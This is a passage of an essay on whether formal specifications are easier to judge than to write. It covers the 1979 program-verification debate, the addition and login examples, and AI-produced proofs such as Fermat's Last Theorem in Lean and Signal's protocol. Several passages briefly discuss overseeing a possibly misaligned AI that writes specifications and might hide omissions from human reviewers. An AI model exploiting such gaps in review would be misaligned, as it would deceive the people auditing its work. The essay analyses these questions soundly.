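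The journal printed replies in November 1979 under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. W. D. Maurer, who worked on verification, accepted the logical objection but denied that it was fatal. Maurer in effect separated verification from validation, and wrote that "we have no way of proving what users want". Establishing correctness therefore takes a formal step and an informal one, and each is useless without the other. Maurer expected the remaining bugs in verified programs to resemble the behaviour of workers who obey every rule to the letter. For example, a program might send out a cheque for $0.00 because its specification didn't forbid it.

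Joshua Turner, who worked for an insurance company, drew a harsher conclusion from the same facts. A verifier needs a machine-readable specification, which Turner regarded as another program, about as long as the program being verified and just as prone to error. A verifier could then show only that one encoding matched another. In response, De Millo and colleagues asked why anyone would bother with the program if the specification were less error-prone.

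*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) criticizes program verification, but it also suggests why a specification might be easy to check. A specification describes what should happen, while a program has to describe how to do it. For a milk delivery service, the specification might require one delivery at each store and the shortest total driving distance. The program would have to give the driver turn-by-turn directions. A specification can therefore be much shorter than its program, and a reader can understand it without knowing how to carry it out.

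A short specification can still be wrong, as another of Smith's examples shows. Someone wants a program that splits a number *C* into two factors *A* and *B*, and specifies that *A* × *B* = *C*. This is too weak, because it allows the program to return 1 and 14 when given 14. After a rule that neither factor may be 1 is added, the next program returns −1 and −14. Smith stops there, but the obvious next repair, requiring both factors to be greater than 1, makes the specification too strong, because no program can meet it when *C* is 7 or any other prime.

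Smith concluded that a proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions are compatible, and wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency". Smith was more worried about the models behind both descriptions. In October 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet attack because its radar was picking up reflections from the rising moon. A proof that the software met its specification would probably not have helped, because the designers' model had left out the moon. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson also says that such proofs show only consistency, and adds that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

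The philosopher James Fetzer often appears alongside these critics, but his argument in *Program verification* (1988) was about machines. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it. A program in a computer's memory causes physical events, and a proof about the abstract program cannot guarantee those events, as Paulson (2025) summarises the argument in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. This worry would remain even if the specification matched the intent perfectly.

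Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, briefly refutes the claim that verification is impossible. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", a one-step proof shows that the program meets it, and no hardware fault can change that. The refutation works only because the specification is vacuous. In a later exchange, Fetzer insisted that verification could exist as a branch of applied mathematics, a view close to that of its defenders.

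One of those defenders, John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, proposed writing two specifications for any program that acts on the world in his draft reply, *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989). For a program that directs landings at an airport, the first would cover only its inputs and outputs, such as clearing an aircraft to land after the previous one has left the runway. People can determine mathematically whether the program meets this specification. The second would require that aircraft land safely, which also depends on sensors, radios and obedient pilots. Given a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft, someone might prove that meeting the first specification ensures the second. People would then have to judge whether the theory is true of real pilots.

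Leslie Lamport defended verification in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*. In a later note on that letter, he said that De Millo and colleagues had made excellent observations but drawn the wrong conclusions. This seems fair with regard to the informal transition. Nobody in the debate found a way to eliminate it, but Maurer and McCarthy could accept it and still have good reasons to prove programs correct.

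### Specifying the specification

An engineer might try to eliminate the informal step by formalising the intent as a second specification, $S_2$, and having a machine prove that the original specification *S* agrees with it. Somebody would still have to judge whether $S_2$ captures the intent. A third specification would have the same problem, and so would a language model trained to predict what people want, because somebody would have to judge its predictions.

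In a 1979 letter, Harvey Abramson raised a similar regress by asking what verifies a program that verifies other programs. McCarthy answered that a verifier is a single program that many people use, so it deserves a great deal of human scrutiny. He added that it can also check a proof of its own correctness. This isn't conclusive, but a bug is unlikely to take exactly the form that makes the verifier wrongly accept that proof.

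These answers help much less with specifications. Many projects can share a definition such as "rearrangement", so it can get as much scrutiny as a verifier. But most systems also need requirements of their own, which far fewer people will examine. A specification also contains no test of whether it matches what somebody wanted. For that problem, McCarthy recommended redundant specifications, which catch slips but not a misunderstanding they all share.

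A regress is a problem only if every step needs a proof. Otherwise, it can stop at a text that people can judge. Moving from *S* to $S_2$ is progress when $S_2$ is simpler, as when a two-clause definition of sorting replaces a long description of a fast sorting routine. De Millo and colleagues quote the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who held that "intuition is the final authority" on whether a precise definition matches a vague idea.

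Comparing two formal texts is also much less useful if one of them has been adapted to the other. De Millo and colleagues argued that when a program fails, programmers change the program to fit the specification, or the specification to fit the program, and soon neither is an independent check on the other. Claude's one-gigabyte limit in the compression theorem is a mild example of this.

### Judging without a checker

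None of this establishes that specifications are hard to judge, because people can sometimes recognise what no program can check. De Millo and colleagues give the example of SYNCHEM, a program for synthesising organic chemicals. Its users judged it by whether it synthesised the chemical, although it was not at all clear how to begin formalising that standard. Keles compares user interfaces to car seats. No mathematical formula exists for a car seat, but a driver can tell whether one is comfortable by sitting in it.

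Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical software for ten years, wrote in 1979 that users invariably detect specification errors very quickly. He also cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 48% of their staff hours on maintaining and enhancing software. Of that time, 40% went to enhancements that users wanted and only 17% to emergency fixes and routine debugging. Not all enhancements correct mistakes, since people's needs change, but the survey suggests that users had little trouble saying what they wanted changed.

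In all these cases, though, people were evaluating *I*(*b*) for behaviours they had observed. The chemist looks at the chemical, the driver sits in the seat, and Hill's users had a working system in front of them. Someone who approves a specification in advance has only the formula and has to imagine the behaviours it allows.

The false alarm at Thule shows how much these abilities can differ. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe the warning, because Khrushchev was in New York, international tensions weren't particularly high, and the system was new. They judged this one behaviour correctly, using facts that no specification of a radar system would have mentioned. The designers presumably hadn't wanted the system to report the moon as a missile attack either, but nobody had asked them about that case.

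Hill found that when people waited for a specification error to show up in the system's behaviour, correcting it often meant rewriting much of the system, because the programmers had already built it. For some systems, waiting is not an option. Smith was writing about the American plan for a missile defence system, which would need at least ten million lines of code, and hoped that nobody would ever see how it behaved in a real attack.

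## Judging a specification, writing it, and judging the output

The chemist, the driver and Hill's users were all judging results, as are the people in most everyday examples of easy checking. AI alignment researcher Jan Leike points out in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that deciding which smartphone you prefer is much easier than building one. But a customer can try the phone, whereas someone approving a specification may have nothing to try.

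Someone who wants a program can take on any of three tasks:

- writing a specification for it
- judging a specification that another person or an AI has written
- judging the program directly, by running it and looking at the output

If judging a specification is easier than writing one, people gain by letting an AI write it. If judging a specification is easier than judging the program's output, people gain by having a specification at all, instead of watching what the program does and complaining when it goes wrong. Evidence for one of these comparisons often doesn't support the other.

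### Three true laws of addition

Mayer (2023), in *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, asks how anyone could prove that a program adds correctly without already knowing the add function. Mayer's answer is that they would need to know exactly which properties make a program add. Suppose an AI proposes three properties for a program *f* that takes two whole numbers, neither of them negative:

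$$f(a,b)=f(b,a),\qquad f(f(a,b),c)=f(a,f(b,c)),\qquad f(a,0)=a.$$

In words, the order and grouping of the numbers make no difference, and adding zero changes nothing. Anyone who remembers school arithmetic can confirm that all three properties are true of addition. But they are also true of a program that returns the larger of its two inputs, which gives 3 for 2 and 3 rather than 5.

One more clause fixes this: $f(a,1)=a+1$, where $a+1$ just means the next number after *a*. Putting *c* = 1 in the grouping law then gives

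$$f(a,b+1)=f(a,f(b,1))=f(f(a,b),1)=f(a,b)+1.$$

The result is *a* when *b* is 0, and it goes up by one whenever *b* does. Only addition behaves like that.

Someone writing this specification has to come up with enough clauses to rule out every operation except addition. A reader has to notice that something is missing to reject the three-clause version, probably by thinking of "the larger of the two" or another operation that obeys the same laws. Judging the output doesn't require that ingenuity, because anyone who sees 2 and 3 produce 3 knows that the program doesn't add. But a program that adds correctly up to a million and returns nonsense after that would satisfy a person who tried a few sums, even though the four-clause specification rules it out.

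### Wrong clauses and missing clauses

If the AI had proposed $f(a,0)=0$, the reader could have tried an example and seen that the clause was wrong. As with sorting, a missing clause is harder to spot, because the reader has to think of the requirement first. To be confident that nothing is missing, the reader has to go through everything they want from the program, which is a large part of what the author had to do.

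This is the main reason to suspect that judging a specification is generation-hard, meaning that nobody can do it reliably with much less work than it takes to write one. A judge can always write their own specification and compare the two, so judging never has to take much more work than writing.

John Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* makes a similar point about shopping. Wentworth expects that thorough research into almost any object in the house would reveal unobvious faults that would have been worth paying to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix these faults. A commenter reports the opposite experience, that learning more about popular products mostly reveals clever features they hadn't noticed. Wentworth thinks the disagreement is testable, but that testing it would take a lot of work because someone would have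 to research many products in depth.

Another participant in the discussion divides work that is hard to check into two kinds. In the first, reviewers are unsure and can reject the work or ask for an explanation. In the second, the dangerous kind, they are sure but have overlooked something. The participant expects this to be rare with a good reviewer. That seems optimistic for missing clauses, because they don't make a reader hesitate the way a confusing clause does.

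Some invented numbers give an idea of how much a judge can add. Suppose an intent consists of *n* requirements, the author remembers each with probability *p*, and the judge thinks of each one the author forgot with probability *q*. If all of this is independent, the chance that the final specification covers everything is

$$\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-q)\bigr)^n.$$

If a specification has 20 requirements and its author remembers each one 95% of the time, the author includes all of them only 36% of the time. A judge who catches half of the omissions raises this to 60%. To reach 95%, the judge has to catch each omission 95% of the time, and so has to be as good at thinking of requirements as the author.

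So even a fairly casual review is worth having, but a review that justifies confidence requires thorough knowledge of what the system needs. The calculation also overestimates how much the judge will catch, because it assumes that the judge and the author forget different things. If neither has come across a certain kind of failure, the review won't catch it.

The judge avoids some of the author's work. The author has already found formal wording for most of the requirements, and reading those clauses may help the judge think of others. Judging is much easier than writing if most of the work lies in finding the wording, but not if most of it lies in thinking of the requirements.

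### A computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials

Tegmark and Omohundro's requirement that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials fits on one line:

$$\forall p\,\forall t\;\bigl(\mathrm{Access}(p,t)\Rightarrow\exists c\,(\mathrm{Presented}(p,c,t)\wedge\mathrm{Valid}(c,t))\bigr).$$

Whenever a person *p* has access at time *t*, that person has presented some credential *c* that is valid at the time. Nothing in the line looks wrong. A reader who wants to know whether it describes a secure computer has to bring up everything in the left-hand column below:

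| What the reader has to think of | What follows from the one-line specification |
|---|---|
| Stolen or guessed passwords | A thief who types the right password has presented a valid credential, so the thief may enter. |
| Account recovery | If a reset link counts as a credential, whoever controls the owner's email can enter. If it doesn't, an owner who forgets the password can't use the link to get back in. |
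| Physical access | Someone who takes out the disk and reads it on another machine has arguably never had access to this computer. |
| Side channels | Someone may work out a secret key from how long the computer takes over a calculation, or how much power it draws, without ever logging in. |
| What counts as access | A public website answers requests from strangers. If that is access, the specification forbids the website. If it isn't, someone has to say which requests go too far. |
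| Legitimate users | A computer that never lets anybody in satisfies the specification. |

The last row has the same problem as the empty list, and so does a policy that locks out the owner. In both of these access cases, the specification needs a clause about who must be able to get in.

Tegmark and Omohundro know about most of these dangers. In the same paper, they list password resets among the things that need securing and call for precise models of what an adversary can do. They describe an attack on a chip in which a rare instruction gradually charges a hidden capacitor until it opens a back door. They expect AI systems to manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and a bribed employee has valid credentials. They also mention that the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years, so anyone who entered eight zeros would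 have met the one-line specification.

They claimed only that the specification is easy to write, and they were right. Proving the specification would be valuable even on the narrowest reading, in which "access" means a session that the login software has opened, because the proof would rule out bugs that let an intruder skip the password check. But a buyer who hears "nobody can gain access without valid credentials" may take it to cover everything in the table.

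The effort of judging depends on what the judge already knows. An experienced security engineer could probably produce most of the table from memory in a few minutes and then add new rows, while someone who has never worked in security might stop after listing stolen passwords.

Adding the missing clauses can be harder than thinking of them. To exclude stolen passwords, the specification has to refer to who is typing, which the computer can't observe directly. To exclude the chip attack, it needs a model of the hardware. Mayer describes a similar gap in a proof that a program will halt within a day. If the program exploits a bug in the operating system to turn itself into a different program, the machine may keep running. To notice this gap, someone reading "the program halts within one day" would have to ask what else might still be running on the second day.

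### Easier than writing, or just easy?

In his post, Wentworth guesses that he and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, expect such different things from AI because Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify and is therefore happy to delegate research to AI. According to one commenter, Christiano didn't reply. Another participant calls the description inaccurate and says that Christiano thinks it is hard, for example, to verify whether a job candidate is good at their work. The dispute that followed is therefore between Wentworth and other readers, and is poor evidence of what Christiano thinks.

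The comment that discusses choosing a refrigerator also directly addresses formal specifications. In its example, a customer outsources part of an app and the contractor sends back a large chunk of code. In principle, formal verification could show that the code does what the customer wants and has no security holes. In practice, according to the comment, expressing what you want in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code, even if you understand what you want, and often you don't.

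The comment compares writing a specification with writing a program. If it is right, supporters of provably safe AI can't treat the specification as a small task left over at the end. But it doesn't show whether *judging* a specification is easier than writing one. If an AI writes the specification, the customer doesn't have to do the work the comment describes, and only has to judge whether the specification is right.

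The best reply in the thread is that Wentworth's post attacks the claim that verification is *easy*, whereas people who favour delegation say it is *easier than* generation. The commenter doesn't much mind if buyers miss a refrigerator's faults, unless creating a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them.

The reply also applies well to specifications. A reader who fails to notice that an AI's login specification omits account recovery might well have forgotten it when writing their own. If an AI's draft has fewer faults after human review than a specification written by a person alone, people should use the AI's draft, even if the review is imperfect. This assumes that the AI isn't trying to hide anything.

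This doesn't mean anyone should trust the result. A commenter accuses the post of switching between the claim that some properties are hard to verify and the claim that most important ones are. Wentworth answers that a single property is enough, if people need it to survive and can't verify it. One of his candidates is whether a system's notion of "human" or "dead" extends to new cases the same way ours does.

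On the other side, a participant argues that a sensible overseer can allow for the chance that an AI is misaligned, give it tasks that are particularly easy to check, and still benefit on average. This policy works well for refrigerators and most software, because the gains from many successful tasks can outweigh an occasional missed fault, but it helps less when one missed fault could be a catastrophe.

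Another comment in the thread suggests a way judging could be harder than writing. Writers can stay within the part of the subject they understand well, but judges have to assess whatever they are given. A person writing a login specification might use only ideas they know, whereas an AI's version might rely on a model of cryptography that person has never seen. The judge can ask for a simpler version, as in the argument about halting programs, but sometimes it will leave out a protection the system needs.

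### When a short specification helps

For the same reason as Smith, Mayer expects specifications to be much shorter than programs on average. For example, the compression theorem is one line long, far shorter than a compression library.

Mayer also notices a problem from software testing. In property-based testing, programmers state properties that the output should have, and a tool tries the program on many inputs. They frequently find that they have accidentally reimplemented the code they wanted to test. Addition shows how this happens. The most obvious complete specification has two clauses:

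$$f(a,0)=a,\qquad f(a,b+1)=f(a,b)+1.$$

This specification is already a program, although a slow one. To compute 2 + 3, it starts from 2 and adds 1 three times. Someone who judges it has to judge it as they would any other code.

How much shorter a specification can be than its program depends on the task. In sorting and compression, the relation between input and output is simple but achieving it is complicated, so the specification can be far shorter. But if a payroll program like the French railway's has to pay the right amount in every case, its specification must include every pay rate or refer to a table of them, and an auditor who wants to catch a wrong rate has to check the table. Insurance software probably also consists largely of rules and exceptions, which may be why Turner expected specifications to be as long as programs.

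Even a specification that repeats the program can be easier to read than the program, because it doesn't have to be fast. But the length of the main formula is a poor guide to the work of judging it, because the reader must also judge the definitions it uses. The definition of "valid" in the login specification might run to pages. Omissions also make a specification shorter. The faulty three-clause specification of addition is shorter than the four-clause one, and the login specification fits on a line partly because it leaves so much out.

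### Looking at the output instead

Several readers of Wentworth's post object that people can judge products well without understanding them. Someone who couldn't make a water bottle or a pepper grinder can still tell that the bottle doesn't leak and the grinder grinds pepper. Another participant argues that giving feedback on whether a situation is good is much easier and more reliable than acting to bring about a good one, and that social reformers forget this when they assume they can create a better norm as easily as they can recognise an injustice. A norm resembles a specification in that it has to work in cases its writers haven't seen.

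These are good reasons to expect that judging one output will usually be easier than judging a specification. But a specification covers every output. If judging the specification takes time *J* and judging one output takes time *o*, inspecting all of *n* outputs takes longer whenever

$$n \times o > J.$$

At ten seconds per output, a person can judge 2,880 outputs in an eight-hour day. If writing a specification takes two working weeks, the same person could judge 28,800 outputs in that time. For a program that somebody runs a few hundred times, judging the outputs is the better use of time. A large payment system might produce 28,800 outputs in minutes, so people could inspect only a sample, which may not include a rare fault.

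Some outputs are also hard to judge individually. In an example from the same comment as the refrigerator, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that they get a single chance to launch. One of them makes a backup connector. The launch fails, and the worker can't tell whether the connector caused the failure, because finding the faulty part would be a large and expensive project. With a good specification for the connector, the worker could have tested it before the launch.

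Leike also allows for exceptions, and gives cryptography as an obvious one, since encrypting something is much easier than breaking the encryption. Leike's question is whether checking is easier for the tasks people care about. For output, that depends on whether what matters is visible in it. A leak in a water bottle is visible, but a list of successful logins looks the same whether or not one of the passwords was stolen.

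### Wants that people can't state, or don't have yet

So far, the judge has known what they want and only had to compare a text or an output with it. According to the essay *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, the more fundamental difficulty is that "we often don't know what we want the spec to be." Its example is a program that should distinguish parks from birds. A person could explain the task to someone else by showing pictures of each, but the pictures are only examples, and a formal specification would have to define the human concepts themselves.

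People can easily tell whether a photograph shows a park or a bird without being able to state the criteria they use. This is a serious problem for a specification, but it hardly matters to someone looking at the output, who will notice straight away if the program labels a duck as a park. The essay adds that experts work out suitable specifications all the time, and that doing so is a skill people have to develop, like programming.

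In other cases, the intent itself is incomplete. Suppose a charity asks for a program that merges duplicate entries in its address list. Nobody at the charity has thought about a father and son who have the same name and live at the same address. A formal specification has to require merging their entries, forbid it, or allow either, and allowing either leaves the choice to the program. The charity doesn't yet have an intent about this case for the specification to match. If an AI wrote the specification, the AI has in effect made the decision for the charity.

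An auditor who notices the case can decide it on the spot, and the specification has helped the charity find out what it wants. But "merge entries with the same name and address" sounds so reasonable that the auditor probably won't think of the father and son. The charity may find out only when one of them asks why the letters have stopped. Checking the output might not reveal the mistake any sooner, because the merged list contains one ordinary entry and no sign that there used to be two.

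Seeing a result can also show people that they want something else. A comment under Wentworth's post describes a hypothetical customer who gives a programmer vague criteria for an app. The programmer explains how the finished app works, and after a long discussion the customer is sure it isn't what they wanted. The customer has judged the output correctly but may still not know how to specify what they do want.

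A programmer in the same discussion says this varies with the size of the question. Reviewing a colleague's finished code is usually much faster than writing it. Judging whether it was the right feature to build often requires knowing the plan for the whole project, and the programmer would rather run the project than approve somebody else's design. A few months after release, people can usually tell from how the feature is used whether it was worth building. Another participant thinks people can usually check a piece of work without knowing the whole plan.

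Changing standards cause trouble for direct inspection as well. Someone who grades a hundred outputs may realise at the fiftieth that they care about something they had ignored, so the first 49 grades no longer reflect what they want. But they can apply the new standard to the next output immediately. With a specification, somebody has to work out the general rule behind the new preference and write it down, and then the program and the proof may have to change too.

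When a proof took as much work as seL4's, few people could have changed their specifications often. If machines can easily redo the program and the proof, people can approve a rough specification, test the program, and amend the specification when the results surprise them. The charity could run the merger on last year's list and see which entries disappeared. Judging output then becomes part of writing the specification, and much of the disadvantage goes away.

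Judging the output works only if people can see realistic output before it does any damage. A test run of the address list takes little effort and does no harm. For a missile defence system, people would have to rely on simulated attacks, and they could judge its response only to situations somebody thought to simulate. They would not see how it handles a moonrise, for example, unless somebody had included one.

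## Specifications that are easy to judge

Mathematicians agreed on what Fermat's Last Theorem states throughout the 350 years they spent looking for a proof. In August 2026 Claude wrote a complete proof in Lean, which is the best example so far of people checking a statement and leaving the proof to machines.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of Claude agents, working largely on their own, produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. A person looking at one line per second, eight hours a day, would need about 450 days to get through it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

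### A statement settled in advance

In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version of the theorem is

$$\forall n\ge 3\;\;\forall a,b,c\in\mathbb{N}\;\bigl(a\neq 0\wedge b\neq 0\wedge c\neq 0\;\Rightarrow\; a^n+b^n\neq c^n\bigr).$$

A reader can test this line by looking for counterexamples. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so without the three conditions on *a*, *b* and *c* the statement would be false, because $0^3+1^3=1^3$. Trying to prove the theorem would have exposed that mistake, but it would not have exposed an unnecessary condition. If the theorem covered only exponents divisible by 4, it would still have a short, valid proof, since Fermat proved that case. But a reader would easily notice the extra condition in a statement this short.

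A comparator, a program that checks whether a proved theorem is the one somebody wrote down beforehand, confirmed that Claude's theorem has the same statement as Mathlib's, so readers don't have to rely on spotting a difference themselves. Specialists had good reason to look at Mathlib's statement before Claude did, because the mathematician Kevin Buzzard has led an effort to prove the theorem in Lean since 2024.

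The comparator can't check whether Mathlib's statement means what mathematicians mean. A reader has to trust the definitions of whole numbers, addition and powers for that. Each is about as safe as a definition can be, because so much else depends on it. Lean (2026) reports more than 270,000 formalised theorems from over 750 contributors, and a wrong definition of addition would have caused problems in many of them.

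The reader also has to trust Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, these let a proof treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, treat related objects as equal after sorting them into classes, and pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. The checking software also has to work. Both Lean and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the proof.

Most of the 13 million lines concern much harder objects, such as modular curves and Hecke operators. Nobody has to judge those definitions to trust the theorem. If Claude had defined a Hecke operator wrongly and still completed the proof, the proof would still establish Fermat's Last Theorem, because the theorem's statement doesn't mention Hecke operators. The agents checked one another's intermediate statements and caught several false ones early, which mainly saved them from trying to prove something impossible.

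This changes if someone wants to use one of the 29,511 intermediate theorems for its own sake. Claude proved several famous results along the way, but only in the special cases the argument needed. Anthropic reports that Buzzard considers the work robust enough to build on. A mathematician who cites Claude's version of one of these results would still have to read its statement and the definitions behind it, which are much longer than one line.

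### One property for 123 libraries

The intent behind software is rarely as complete as the intent behind Fermat's Last Theorem, but part of it can be just as clear. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the formal verification company Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

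They started from fuzz tests. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watching for crashes, and Google runs a service, OSS-Fuzz, that does this for open-source software. Each fuzz test is a small program that takes some bytes and passes them to a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property that Claude proved for 239 of these entry points. For a compiled test program *P*, it is

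$$\forall x\;\bigl(|x|<64\text{ MB}\;\Rightarrow\; P\text{ exits normally on input }x\bigr),$$

where exiting normally means that there is no crash, no memory-safety error (such as reading outside the memory the program has reserved) and no failed assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try more than a tiny fraction of them.

To capture an intent completely, a specification has to agree with it on every behaviour. A single property only has to allow everything that people want:

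$$\forall b\;\bigl(I(b)\Rightarrow S(b)\bigr).$$

This removes the hardest part of judging, which is thinking of what a specification has left out. Users of an image library and users of a spreadsheet library want different things, but hardly any of them want the library to crash. Someone can therefore approve the no-crash property once for all the libraries, without knowing what they are for. Divided among all the entry points, an hour spent thinking about the property comes to 15 seconds each.

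The rule that a program must never crash is easy to judge, but a proof of it shows nothing else about the program. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a black rectangle would pass, provided it didn't crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with faults of this kind, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Automated tools usually miss them because the program keeps running. A crash is a useful sign of trouble in any program because recognising one doesn't require knowing the program's purpose, but this also means that a rule against crashes can't express that purpose.

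Assertions add a little to the guarantee. If a fuzz test asserts that decompressing a file restores the original, the proof covers that too. But the guarantee then depends on how well the test is written. A test that never calls a particular function gives no guarantee about it, and a test that exits immediately would be very easy to prove safe.

The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, according to OpenNET's Russian-language article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. During this work, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

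Nobody needs to read those lines, but the trusted base is bigger than Fermat's. It includes Rocq's checker and mathematical models of the RISC-V processor and of how Linux behaves. EconoTimes explains that the model also assumes the program runs in a single thread with a fixed amount of memory. An error in any of these could make a valid proof misleading. Keles accepts that working on compiled code shrinks the trusted base, because a compiler bug can no longer undermine the result, but still calls what remains "huge".

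Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, and compiling the same source code for x86 produces different instructions, which the RISC-V proofs don't cover. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof covering everything a Linux process does as it runs one particular kind of x86 program. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V, but people can build and examine the model once, then use it for many programs.

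### Goals that other people have already examined

Signal's encryption needs a more specific guarantee than the absence of crashes. In November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. They put the proof at over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million.

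Ganglani (2026) reports in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* that a mix of AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and that human experts reviewed every specification before the agents began the proofs. This process resembles level 5 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, where AI writes formal specifications and people audit them.

The reviewers could compare the formal text with goals that cryptographers had already studied in public. *A formal security analysis of the Signal messaging protocol*, for example, analyses how two users agree on keys and then update them with every message. One aim of the updates is post-compromise security, which means someone who steals a user's current keys should eventually become unable to read that user's messages.

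Suppose a formal specification required only that an attacker who has never stolen any keys can't read messages. This leaves out post-compromise security, but a reader might well approve it because it is true of Signal and sounds like a reasonable definition of privacy. A reviewer who has the list of published goals doesn't have to think of key theft on their own, because the list includes it. The reviewer still needs expertise to recognise whether a formula about attackers and keys expresses the goal.

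EconoTimes reports that the proof covers only a harness, a small program built around Signal's code for one-to-one sessions and messages, and not Signal's whole library. Ganglani adds that the proof doesn't rule out crashes or memory leaks, and that nobody verified the Signal app itself. Users also have to trust Lean's checker and the model of the machine. Proofs about cryptography normally assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve.

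Published standards can play the same role as Signal's published goals. OpenNET reports that, in the project with Theorem, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, a public description of the zlib format. Programmers have implemented that standard since 1996, so they have had many chances to find its mistakes. Someone still has to translate the standard into formal language, but others can compare the two texts.

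Proofs that take little human effort can make that comparison easier. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a way of verifying cryptographic Rust code as programmers wrote it. The researchers keep their formal specifications close to the published standards and word their theorems for easy review, even when this makes the proofs longer. This took a lot of extra work when people wrote the proofs, but with AI agents doing most of it, it makes sense to accept a thousand extra lines of proof in exchange for a theorem that a cryptographer can read in a minute.

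### The old program as the specification

Sometimes people want a new program to do exactly what an old one does. The old program is then already a formal statement of what they want, and a machine can compare the two.

Theorem's *lf-lean* applies this idea to *Logical Foundations*, a textbook from the same series as the chapter on sorting. The researchers wanted to translate its definitions and theorems from Rocq to Lean. They built a tool that reads a Rocq statement and generates the theorem that any correct translation must satisfy, so they didn't have to write a specification for each of the 1,276 statements. An AI agent writes the Lean translation, another program converts it back into Rocq, and the agent proves that the result is equivalent to the original. A grader then checks that the proof is valid, proves the generated theorem, and doesn't rely on extra assumptions.

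AI agents translated 1,237 of the statements, or 97%, without help. People spent about 15 hours solving six difficult ones that were blocking the other 33, which the agents then translated. Theorem estimates that translating everything by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years.

People still had to decide what "equivalent" should mean, and this was harder than it sounds. Strict equality is too strong, because Rocq treats two copies of the same data type in different files as different types. Mathematicians usually relax equality to isomorphism, which requires a way of converting each type into the other and back without losing anything:

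$$\mathrm{from}(\mathrm{to}(x))=x,\qquad \mathrm{to}(\mathrm{from}(y))=y.$$

This works for data but is too weak for theorems. Proof assistants treat a statement as a type whose elements are its proofs, and Lean regards all proofs of the same statement as identical. Every true statement therefore has exactly one element, which makes any two true statements isomorphic. By that standard, "1 = 1" would be a correct translation of "2 = 2". Theorem gives a more worrying example, in which "True" would be a correct translation of "my C++ compiler is correct" as long as the compiler is correct.

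Theorem's final definition also requires the structure to match. If the original applies an operation to two parts, the translation must apply a corresponding operation to the corresponding parts, and the two operations must also agree on all other matching inputs. If the researchers had missed the problem, it would have affected every theorem in the book. But they only had to fix it once, and one careful review of the definition covers all 1,276 statements.

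A translation that matches the original program also reproduces its mistakes. If a program that merges an address list deletes the entry for a son who shares his father's name and address, a faithful translation will delete it too, with a proof that it behaves as before. A corrected version that kept both entries could not be proved equivalent, because it would behave differently. Some customers will want the old behaviour anyway, since other software may depend on its quirks, and a company replacing a payroll system may prefer to change one thing at a time. But for anyone who wants the right behaviour, the old program is a good specification only to the extent that it was correct.

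People define much software by what an existing program does, and Python is one example. Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that Python has a manual but no precise written definition, so in practice it means whatever the program CPython does. They had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line, test each copy against the original on tens of thousands of inputs, and prove theorems about the copy. So far, a second agent has accepted the work on 4,071 functions, and 16% of CPython is complete.

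The project has also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. Copying a program can therefore reveal its bugs, because writing a proof forces someone to work out what the program does in odd cases. But equivalence to CPython couldn't have shown that these behaviours were bugs. That is easy to judge for the crashes, but for some of the other reports it presumably depends on what Python's developers meant.

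### Accepting or rejecting one finding at a time

Amazon's cloud customers write access policies that determine who may read their files or use their servers. These policies are formal and usually fairly short, but people still misread them. Suppose a company's policy lets everybody read a folder of reports, then denies any request that comes from outside the office network *and* from outside the company's own account. The company may have wanted to let in only employees at the office. But the policy refuses a request only when both conditions hold, so a visitor on the office network can read the reports.

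Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer, released in 2019, translates such policies into logical formulas and works out what access they give outsiders. It presents the results as short findings. In this example, the finding would be that anyone on the office network can read the folder. Customers archive the finding if they meant to allow that access, and change the policy if they didn't.

The customer never has to write a specification or read a formula. Each finding uses the same few terms to describe who can do what to which resource, and under which conditions. The analysis is also meant to cover every way the policy admits outsiders, so the customer doesn't have to think of cases like the visitor on the office network. For this one kind of question, the customer only has to recognise unwanted access.

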